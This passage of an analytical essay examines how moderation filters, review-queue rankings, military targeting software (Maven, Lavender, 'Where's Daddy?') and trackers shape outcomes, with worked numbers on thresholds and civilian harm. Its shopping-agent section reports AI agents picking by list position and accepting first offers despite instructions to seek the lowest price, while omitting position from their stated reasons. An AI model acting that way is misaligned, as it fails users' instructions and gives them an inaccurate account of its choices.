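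However, a platform can also reduce its mistakes by removing fewer posts, as Social Media Today objected. Suppose a filter removes 100 posts, 80 of them rightly. With a higher threshold, it removes 50, 47 of them rightly. Wrongful removals fall 85%, from 20 to 3, but 33 more harmful posts stay up. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, rises from 80% to 94%. Meta began publishing its global precision late in 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, but these figures don't measure how many harmful posts were missed.

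Average precision also doesn't show how accurate a filter is near its removal threshold. Most removed posts score well above the threshold, so 91% of all removals can be correct even if many of those just above it are wrong.

Meta measures misses by prevalence, which estimates from samples how much of what users view breaks the rules. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21%, roughly three times its level before the change.

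The series isn't consistent, so the figures may not be as bad as they look. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that several prevalence figures rose largely because new training and workflows changed how reviewers labelled the samples. As with the rat livers, the count depends on how people classify borderline cases. Meta attributes the 2026 rise to events in the world instead. Prevalence also covers only violations of the current rules, so it excludes posts that Meta used to ban and now permits.

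Outside researchers found much larger increases in abusive Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, collected nearly eight million comments aimed at 100 members, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). It used an AI system to find those that probably broke Meta's current rules, then compared the six months before Meta's changes with the six months after. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hate speech from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025.

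Both could be true, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook. The cause is less certain. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the researchers also blamed greater exposure to political content, which would bring more angry people to these pages regardless of the filter. Researchers can also collect only the comments still online, so the count would rise if Meta removed fewer threats, even if people wrote no more than before. Without comparable pages where the filter stayed the same, the study cannot separate these effects.

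User reports don't seem to make up for the missing detection. When Anti-Defamation League researchers flagged hateful and extremist content on Instagram, the platform removed 7% of it, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. The League may define hateful content more broadly than Meta does, so leaving up the other 93% wasn't necessarily a mistake in every case, but a platform that now relies on reports needs a much better explanation than differing definitions for removing so little.

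### One cartoon, 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's software deleted it in January 2022 because it matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations. Only three people had viewed the post, and nobody had reported it.

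A human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Meta told the Board that two reviewers normally have to agree before a picture enters this kind of bank, but that safeguard evidently failed here. The software then removed every identical copy it found. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. The share of removals that users appealed isn't public, because Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

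The reviewers who handled the appeals could see the picture, and they were right 210 times out of 215. But each successful appeal restored only one post, and Meta's system kept deleting others because the picture was still in the bank. Meta had an alarm for banked pictures with many successful appeals. It went off, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, and Meta removed it only after the Board took up the case.

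The Oversight Board can take a case only if the user and Meta still disagree when the internal appeal ends, as the Board noted in an earlier decision. This user had lost the appeal because Meta decided, again wrongly, that the cartoon broke a different rule. If the reviewers had been right all 215 times, no user could have brought the cartoon to the Board this way.

The breast-cancer cases began when a classifier trained to detect nudity removed a picture that a user in Brazil had posted for an awareness campaign, with photographs of symptoms. Meta's rules allowed nipples in that context, but the classifier failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese. After the Board's decision, Meta improved how the software read text on images. According to the Board, over 30 days in early 2023 the new version sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old one would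 have removed.

This comes close to measuring outcome sensitivity, because Meta changed one subtask and treated 2,500 posts differently as a result. Probably fewer posts had a different outcome, since reviewers may have removed some of them anyway. The fix had been in place since July 2021, so it may also have spared many posts before anyone published a count.

Errors still occurred. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concerns 15 more posts that Meta removed in October and November 2024, including drawings of symptoms and pictures of mastectomy scars. The users who posted them appealed without success, and Meta restored all 15 after the Board asked about them. Meta had earlier declined to guarantee human review of such appeals, saying that people already reviewed most of them except when capacity ran short.

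### Errors that leave something to appeal

Authors can at least usually see that a platform has removed their post. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to justify each restriction in a statement of reasons, which also goes into a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, sent by 367 platforms. Platforms had made 43% of these decisions fully automatically, or about nine million a day.

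Maynard analysed the database and found that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of statements, nearly all of them about product listings, so the 43% is not a figure for social media. A share calculated for social media alone would still understate how much filters decide. It would classify decisions as automated or not by how the platform reached them, but a post that the filter ignored produces no statement.

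When a filter misses a post it should have caught, someone has to notice and complain. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram account that posted an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal too. Most people would have given up by then, but the user went to the Oversight Board, and only then did Meta remove the image, disable the account and add the image to a matching bank.

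The complainant in that case at least found the image. When a threat is posted in a small group whose members all approve of it, it may never be reported, and the person it targets may learn of it too late or not at all. Sampling posts to estimate prevalence can count such threats, but it doesn't give the victims a decision to appeal.

Demotion is harder to contest for a different reason. The post stays up, so its author may not know it was demoted. When Meta restored the Al-Shifa video and a video of hostages that it had also wrongly kept down, it excluded both from recommendations. The Board could object because Meta had disclosed this, but ordinary users have to guess. Warren's letter mentions Instagram users who posted screenshots showing that their Stories about Palestine got far fewer views than others they had posted the same day. View counts vary for many reasons, so this is weak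 evidence, but the users had little else. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a statement of reasons when they demote a post, which should help users in Europe if platforms comply.

Even when a user appeals a removal, a human reviewer may not see the content. Software rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who lose their accounts by mistake can often appeal only to more AI. Users in the EU can turn to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, but the Centre reports that platforms fail to supply the relevant content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. In those cases, outside reviewers can't see the content they need to judge, just as a company's own reviewers can't see what a filter withholds from them.

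### The argument from volume

The platforms' main defence is that people cannot read everything. Meta counts hundreds of billions of new items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. If the number is 200 billion and each reviewer handles 400 items a day, at a minute each, reading them all would take about 5.5 million reviewers working every day. The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential for detecting violations at this scale. Software is also fast enough to block a video of child abuse before anyone sees it.

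Human reviewers also make mistakes. For example, a person put the police cartoon in the bank. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the company's new AI systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its human reviewers while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Such systems might reduce both kinds of error at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. Meta has an interest in these results because it wants to employ fewer reviewers, but they are plausible.

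However, volume justifies only the use of a filter, not any particular setting of it. The number of comments from the Palestinian territories doesn't help Meta judge how much worse it is to miss a threat than to silence a harmless remark. There is also much less to review once the software has picked out candidates for removal. If Meta removes five million items a day, spending a minute checking each one would take 12,500 reviewers. A company might reasonably decide against hiring that many, but its reason would be the expense.

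Reviewing narrower groups of posts takes little time. Meta's improved software sent 2,500 breast-cancer posts to reviewers in 30 days, or about 83 a day, which one person could review in less than an hour and a half.

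## Ranking and the cases reviewers reach first

A ranking can keep cases from being reviewed even though, unlike a filter, it discards none of them. If N items are waiting and a reviewer has time for K of them, she handles the top K. The remaining N − K get the default, meaning whatever happens to an item that nobody reviews. A reported post usually stays online, and a proposed military target is not struck.

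### Limited capacity

Suppose users have reported five posts and a reviewer has time for two. In this invented example, severity runs from 1 to 10.

| Reported post | Probability of violation | Severity | Expected views | Rank, counting views | Rank, ignoring views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a footballer | 0.9 | 2 | 100,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Health hoax | 0.5 | 4 | 40,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Advert for fake handbags | 0.95 | 1 | 5,000 | 3 | 5 |
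| Death threat in a small group | 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Message urging a teenager to hurt himself | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 2 |

One rule multiplies probability, severity and views, because the platform wants to prevent as much total harm as possible. The other leaves out views, on the grounds that a death threat is just as serious for its target when only fifty people read it. Sensible people could defend either. The reviewer gets the insult and the hoax if views count, and the threat and the message to the teenager if they don't. If all five posts break the platform's policies and she removes every post she sees, switching the ranking rule changes what happens to four of them, even though she makes no mistake under either rule.

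When reviewers can only get to the top K posts, the score of the K-th post acts as a threshold for review, although nobody sets it. This threshold rises when more posts arrive or reviewers are off sick, so the same post may get a review on a quiet day but not during a war.

A low rank can mean a longer wait or no review at all, depending on capacity. If 1,000 posts arrive each day and reviewers handle 600, the 400 lowest-ranked posts are left over. About 600 of the next day's new posts rank above them, so reviewers never reach them. Reviewing posts in order of arrival would be no more neutral. Reviewers would eventually reach every post, but after 30 days the backlog would be 12,000 posts, and a death threat that arrived then would wait 20 days. Platforms therefore have good reason to rank. If reviewers could handle 1,100 posts a day, the order would affect only how long each post waited.

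### Meta's review queue

According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company stopped reviewing reported posts simply in chronological order and had AI put the most critical ones first. Meta lists three main factors: how likely a post is to lead to harm online or offline (severity), how quickly people are sharing it (virality), and how likely it is to break the rules.

These are roughly the columns of the table above, but Meta's descriptions don't give the weights. The weights matter because audiences vary far more than severity. In the table, views differ by a factor of up to 5,000 and severity by at most ten, so multiplying the two lets views dominate. Meta probably does something more careful, since its *How technology helps prioritize review* lists posts about terrorism and suicide, as well as viral posts, among the cases reviewers should see first.

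Ranking posts by how likely they are to be violations makes sense only for some queues. When unreviewed posts stay up, reviewers achieve the most by looking at probable violations first. In an appeals queue, posts stay down until someone restores them, so putting the likeliest violations first would make the people with the best cases wait longest.

### Cross-check

Meta also runs a programme called cross-check, which gives posts from prominent accounts an extra review before the company removes them. Meta says this is meant to prevent mistaken removals. According to disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, cross-check covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down.

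In December 2022, the Oversight Board criticised the programme for delay and unequal treatment. Posts from listed accounts that Meta had identified as violations stayed fully accessible during the extra review, and a decision could take more than five days on average. Ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could apply the full range of Meta's rules. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had less clear routes onto the list. The Board concluded that the programme "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" (Shahid, 2022, *Oversight Board disapproves of Meta’s preferential treatment to high-profile users*).

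The argument for cross-check is again about capacity. Meta takes more than 100 million enforcement actions a day, according to Social Media Today, so some mistakes are inevitable. Giving every action a one-minute second review would take 250,000 reviewers. If only a few actions can get a second review, it seems reasonable to choose those on posts with large audiences, where a wrongful removal affects the most readers.

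However, a large audience makes both kinds of error worse. If a post has a thousand times as many readers, wrongly removing it may be a thousand times as bad, but so may leaving up a real violation. Multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change the threshold in the formula. Audience size is therefore a good reason to review a celebrity's post sooner, but not to leave it up in the meantime. To justify leaving it up, Meta would need another argument, such as that removing a candidate's post before an election does special damage. That argument applies much better to politicians and journalists than to advertisers.

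The Board made 32 recommendations. In a March 2023 update to Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta committed to implementing 11 fully and 15 partly, said it was still assessing one, and declined to act on five. The programme also has its own queue. Meta refers to a "cross-check ranker" that counts an account's inclusion in one part of the programme as one of many factors. Meta has called that part Secondary Sensitive Entity Review since April 2024.

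### The Maven Smart System

Maven, a decision-support system now supplied by the data company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for sorting drone video. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that outsiders can rarely determine what such a system did in a particular strike, so the source of each claim about Maven matters.

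*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a talk on 12 March by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, replacing eight or nine separate systems. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack and with which munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the US command responsible for the Middle East, said on 11 March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise".

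The evidence on ranking is weaker. Klare, citing unnamed senior officials, writes that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. He adds, without naming a source, that commanders can have it list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can reportedly read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare attributes these abilities to Maven's combination with Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

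The claim that Maven ranks targets is plausible. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists passing on priorities for engagement as one task such software can do for an officer who directs artillery and missile fire. But in their quoted remarks, the officials don't explain what "importance" means or whether risk to civilians lowers a target's rank.

Suppose a commander has time to consider only one target today, and a command post on a crowded street is slightly more important than an isolated radar station. If targets are ranked by importance, the command post comes first. She finds the expected civilian harm acceptable and approves the strike. If the ranking had also counted civilian harm, the radar station would have come first, and she would have approved that strike instead. Both approvals may be correct, but the ranking rule determines whether the people on that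 street are in danger today.

Targeting software can account for the risk of civilian harm without using that risk to rank targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen distance of a proposed target. The results can give staff a reason to reject a target, but as described, the tool doesn't rank safer targets higher.

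Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Cooper's official promise that people will keep the last word on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". The promise is harder to keep for what not to shoot, because a commander who works through only the top 300 targets in a list of 2,000 hasn't decided against the other 1,700. Those targets are spared by default, which is good for people living near them but worse for soldiers within range of a missile battery that the software ranked 301st.

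The time available for each approval is uncertain. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, or over 340 a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that, with Maven, 20 people in an army corps did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. If 2,000 people worked 12-hour shifts, they could spend about 70 working hours on each of 340 targets, while 20 people could spend 42 minutes. A team that small would have little time to look beyond the list. These figures don't show that anyone rushed, because the Iran campaign may have had far more staff and software does much of the work that filled the 70 hours.

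Limited capacity can also restrain a military, and faster software removes that restraint. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a *Washington Post* investigation found that Israel's military used AI to generate more targets in Gaza after exhausting a list it had compiled over years. The Israeli military maintains that human analysts make the final call. If an air force can strike 300 targets a day and has only 200 good ones, a ranking spares nothing on the list, and the pressure is to make the list longer. (The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seems to have involved outdated records more than ranking.)

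### Shopping and marketplace agents

A mistaken purchase is much less serious, but researchers can rerun the same purchase thousands of times with the products in a different order. Shopping agents therefore provide the best experimental evidence on ranking.

In the simplest arrangement, an AI shows the user K products and she picks one. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) models this with one set of weights for what the AI displays and another for what the customer buys. A product's chance of taking the first place is its share of the total AI weight, and its chance of taking the next is its share of what remains. Suppose four products have AI weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the AI shows two. The last product appears with probability

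1/10 + (4/10 × 1/6) + (3/10 × 1/7) + (2/10 × 1/8) ≈ 0.23.

A customer who would choose it every time she saw it therefore gets it 23% of the time.

Other agents make the choice themselves. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock shop showing eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then recorded nearly 4,000 choices from each of three models. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving the product to the top left corner instead increased the rate by only half as much.

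The researchers fitted a logit model, in which each product has a score U and the agent picks it with probability proportional to e^U. Position and price each contribute to U. For Claude Sonnet 4, the price contribution was −1.62 × ln(price), so doubling the price lowers U by 1.62 × ln(2), or about 1.1. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price, so the move raised U by about 1.1. This roughly triples the product's chances relative to any rival, since e^1.1 ≈ 3. The move offset a similar price increase for GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

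Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. The effect also persisted when they read a plain text list instead of a web page, though Gemini then favoured the third position over the first.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents acting for up to 100 customers searched a directory, messaged agents acting for up to 300 businesses, received offers and paid. Each customer's agent had instructions to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price. In a test with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third-listed business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

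The order in which offers arrived had a far larger effect. Agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the first offer's advantage at 10 to 30 times. Even GPT-4.1, the least affected, took the first offer from a contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%. An agent told to find the lowest price ought to compare offers, though a person ordering lunch might reasonably take the first. In such a market, a business gains more by replying quickly than by cooking better or charging less.

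Consumer welfare, measured as the value of satisfied requests minus the prices paid, fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

It is only partly clear whether newer models still have these biases, since recent papers can include older models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that an AI shopper picked the first option in 56% of 14,976 trials, rising to about 65% when the products gave it little other basis for choosing, but the models tested include GPT-4o, from 2024. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models, some also from 2024, choose among five hotels. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, a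 modest effect, but around ten times as much for one model.

A poster by Besbes and colleagues reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview still show position effects, which differ from model to model. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) offers a partial explanation based on 7,000 sessions with five models. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort. Some models neglected products in the middle of the list, and more effort reduced this neglect in all of those models. Reasoning costs the provider money, so choosing the effort setting, like choosing other agent defaults, involves a tradeoff between the provider's costs and the user's interest.

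On this evidence, position effects in search results are often small in capable models given time to reason, but nobody should assume this of a particular agent without testing it. The first-offer effect was much larger and appeared in every model that Bansal and colleagues tested, so it is the result most worth replicating on current models.

A confirmation prompt gives the user little help with either bias. Baig and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices and found that list position influenced recommendations but did not appear among the stated reasons. A recommended hotel may have the excellent reviews and fair price given as reasons for choosing it, but the hotel in fourth place may have them too.

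### Can the reviewer scroll down?

A defender of ranking can reply that ranking, unlike filtering, hides nothing. The reviewer can scroll down or sort the list differently, and if she doesn't, that is her decision.

This reply is somewhat persuasive where people have time and good tools. Maven's users can reportedly list targets by several criteria, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe decision-support systems that let staff build their own displays and redesign their workflow. An officer who worries about civilians could sort targets by distance from the nearest school, if the system has accurate records of schools. The hiring manager with a shortlist of five could not re-sort the applicants in this way.

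A reviewer with time for two posts can scroll past the insult and open the death threat, but she still reviews only two. To choose well, she needs to know something about the posts further down, and finding out takes some of the time the ranking was meant to save. Re-sorting the list is faster, and it transfers the value judgment to her. That may be an improvement for a commander, who is accountable for priorities. On a platform with thousands of reviewers, though, a user's chance of getting help would depend on who was on shift.

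People also tend to start at the top of a list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), human participants showed more position bias than AI agents when the options appeared in random order. Wadi and Ma likewise found that a low rank made human shoppers less likely to inspect an item, and that this effect was smaller for agents. A person who takes over a list from an agent may therefore rely on its order more than the agent did.

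Scrolling further down a list can't always make up for its order. An agent may pay for the first offer before the later ones have arrived. A reviewer who reaches a celebrity's post after five days can remove it but can't undo the views it has already had.

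## Detecting and tracking people and objects

Many of the entries ranked in military targeting, or kept in a driverless car's running list of things to avoid, come from a tracker, which is software that follows people or objects over time. Tracking requires judgment as well as measurement. To track vans, for example, designers have to decide what counts as a van, when two sightings show the same van, where vans usually go and when to alert somebody.

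### From sighting to alert

Suppose a camera photographs a market square once a second. The software first marks the parts of each image that probably contain a person or object, using a threshold to decide which parts to mark. Its recall, the share of the people and objects present that it marks, depends on the conditions. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven's detection, and that its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain. Somebody also has to choose where to point the camera, and the software can't detect anything outside the camera's view.

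The software then assigns each object to a category from a list its designers wrote. Objects that fit no category are labeled "other", and the designers have to decide how the system should treat them. They also decide how broad each category is, which matters more for a category like "militant" than for one like "bus".

Next, the software links sightings over time. Suppose one man is walking at 1.5 metres per second and another is standing 2.5 metres away from him. If the software accepts any sighting within three metres of the last one as the same man, it may jump to the bystander. If it accepts only sightings within two metres, it will lose the first man when he starts to run and then treat him as a new person. Using speed, colour and shape as well, as real trackers do, helps, but designers still have to trade one error against the other, and swapped identities are a much less serious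 problem for a shop counting its visitors than for an air force.

Linking errors also add up. Less than two minutes of pictures can contain 100 links, and if each link is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The software predicts an object's path from its linked positions and an assumption about how such objects normally behave. One such assumption might be that cyclists stay in their lane. Most do, but the assumption puts those who don't at risk.

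The last step is to alert the person who decides how to respond. Alerting her early on thin evidence causes false alarms, and alerting her late leaves no time to act. The designers also choose which event triggers the alert, and therefore the situation she will face. For example, the tracked man may be alone on a road when the alert reaches her, or he may be having dinner with his children.

### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

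+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) described two systems that Israel's military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender classified people as suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?" tracked them and issued alerts. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such tools, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their claims.

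According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak calls the method positive-unlabeled learning, in which the software learns from a small number of confirmed militants and measures how much everyone else resembles them. The scores therefore depend heavily on who counts as a confirmed militant. One of +972's sources, who had worked with the data-science team, said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Including them would raise the scores of civilians with similar phone habits.

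The list reportedly held 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women.

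An error rate of 10% on 37,000 people would mean 3,700 mistakes, but the rate probably didn't stay at 10%. B. said that on days without enough targets, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose a list of 20,000 names is 90% right and a lower threshold adds 10,000 names that are 60% right. The longer list would be 80% right, and the number of people listed by mistake would triple from 2,000 to 6,000. The reported 90% accuracy is also ambiguous. +972 describes it in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might count as correct under the first description and a mistake under the second.

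There was a decision point here, but the 20-second check could catch hardly any of these mistakes. B. said that most of them involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. This is a linking error, because the system follows the phone and treats whoever carries it as the same person. Checking that the target is male cannot reveal this error. B. thought he had "zero added value as a human" beyond his stamp of approval. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) warn in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the user of a decision-support system may become a passive approver, and an officer who checks only for a male voice is very close to being one.

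The army could have spent longer checking each name. Fifty analysts working 12-hour shifts could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in a little over ten days. Another officer defended the short check, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and that in war one has to live with the margin of error. The officer was at least open about weighing an analyst's time against a stranger's life, but the army seems to have made that judgment once for everybody on the list.

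"Where's Daddy?" monitored thousands of marked people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The sources said the home was chosen because it was the easiest place to find people, since surveillance data could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. Their families were there too. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas operative in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children.

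Suppose the air force bombs 100 such houses and everyone inside dies. With a 10% error rate, the dead are 90 militants, 10 men marked by mistake and 1,000 others. If Lavender made no mistakes, the air force would bomb only 90 houses, which would save just a tenth of the others. An alert in a place where the men were alone would save all of them. A.'s example is probably too high for an average. According to UN figures cited by +972, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, or about 4.6 per family. Even with four others in each house instead of ten, perfect identification would still save only a tenth of them.

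Defensible alternatives included an alert when the man left home or reached a known military site. The army would have missed some targets this way, since militants spent time in tunnels. A strike on a busy street can also kill passers-by. Israel's military says that Hamas fights from inside civilian buildings. The officers partly agreed, but said these strikes hit men in homes where there was no military activity. With the same list and the same approving officer, changing what triggered the alert would have changed who died in a large share of these strikes.

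The limit on civilian deaths shows that a human decision could still stop an attack. Two of the sources said that the army at first permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. According to B., the army then lowered the limit to five for a while, which made attacks difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Commanders later raised the limit again. An officer who turned down a strike because of the limit could have waited for the man to go out, but the system's next alert would come when the man returned to his family.

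Fairly junior officers could also decide whom the system tracked. One source told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to its list on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), calls such reports completely false. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and says that being in it is not enough to make anyone a target. According to the statement, an analyst has to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using an AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist, and denied having any policy of killing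 tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF and the officers may disagree less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. But their accounts of what Lavender does cannot both be right. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data-science centre explained that his unit ranked people by their likeness to known militants and then set a threshold. This supports the officers, although he was speaking about a machine used in 2021 and stressed that people make the final decisions. Neither IDF statement mentions "Where's Daddy?", which Human Rights Watch (2024) lists among the military's digital tools in Gaza, alongside one that tracked phones to monitor evacuations.

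Later evidence adds detail but not much independent confirmation. A June 2026 paper on Lavender by Woodcock and Rehak concludes that its use systematically violates international law, but Rehak credits journalists for what is known about the data behind it. The documentary *Naza*, shown in Venice in September 2026, contains testimony from soldiers, but one of its two directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote the original investigation. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that a classified Israeli database recorded about 8,900 militants killed. One would expect such a high share of civilians if the army often struck men at home, but the figure covers the whole campaign and cannot isolate the effect of either system.

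In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature on each strike is very little evidence of who is being killed or on what scale. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or more than 400 a day. The article is openly polemical, but the officers' account supports it on this point, since each approval could follow the rules while the threshold, the alert location and the civilian limit determined the total. According to +972's sources, the army had stopped bombing junior militants at home on this scale by April 2024, partly because of American pressure and partly because most of the homes had been damaged or destroyed.

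### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where the founder of ISIS, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was hiding. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends. US aircraft hit the van, then fired again at the men as they fled. The two friends died, and Barakat lost his right hand.

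Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and troops in the middle of a raid need to know when one is coming towards them. The dispute is over the judgment that the vehicle was a threat, and Shabibi doesn't report that the software made that judgment. According to the military, people judged the van to be hostile because of how it behaved.

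NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) shows how little time US forces gave a van's driver to react before an aircraft struck the van. NPR sued for the Pentagon's confidential report on the strike and received a redacted copy. According to the report, the van approached an intersection where US forces had just fought other combatants, then turned onto the road to the compound, with troops about 344 metres ahead. It drove 165 metres before anyone tried to ward it off. An aircraft then fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it and struck it when it kept going. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

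The military maintains that the men were enemy combatants who ignored warning shots. Barakat says that they were driving normally, carried no weapons and saw none of the earlier shots meant to keep civilians indoors. An official later conceded in an email that, contrary to initial reports, nobody had fired from the van. A pilot had taken an explosion after the strike as a sign of weapons on board, but the report could not establish what had exploded. The report's analyst recommended a secret annex with any evidence that the men were fighters, but Central Command found no record of one. The command still called the allegations "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat. The Pentagon later opened a second review but, according to Shabibi, never released the results. Barakat's account looks more credible than the military's on the public evidence.

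A different decision by the commander at Barisha would probably have saved two lives. At 15 miles per hour, the van needed about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres, and a warning at the start would have given the driver ten times as long to stop. The troops would still have had 179 metres between them and the van when it reached the point where the aircraft fired. The commander had room for a warning, though one who fears a car bomb may not want to give up that distance.

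Better detection therefore doesn't help civilians unless the judgement that follows it is good. Suppose software finds 50 vehicles over many raids that people would have missed, and one of them carries fighters. If commanders mistake one harmless vehicle in ten for a threat, they will strike about five vehicles full of civilians for the one carrying fighters. Without the software, all 50 would have driven on, including the one whose fighters might have killed soldiers. Shabibi analysed US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians. The result is consistent with this example, though a comparison over time cannot separate Maven's effect from changes in how the war was fought.

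The commander also knew little about where the van had been. A van that software first detects near a firefight looks suspicious, but if the software has followed it from an olive press, it looks like people going home from work. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, so probably nobody had seen that part of the trip.

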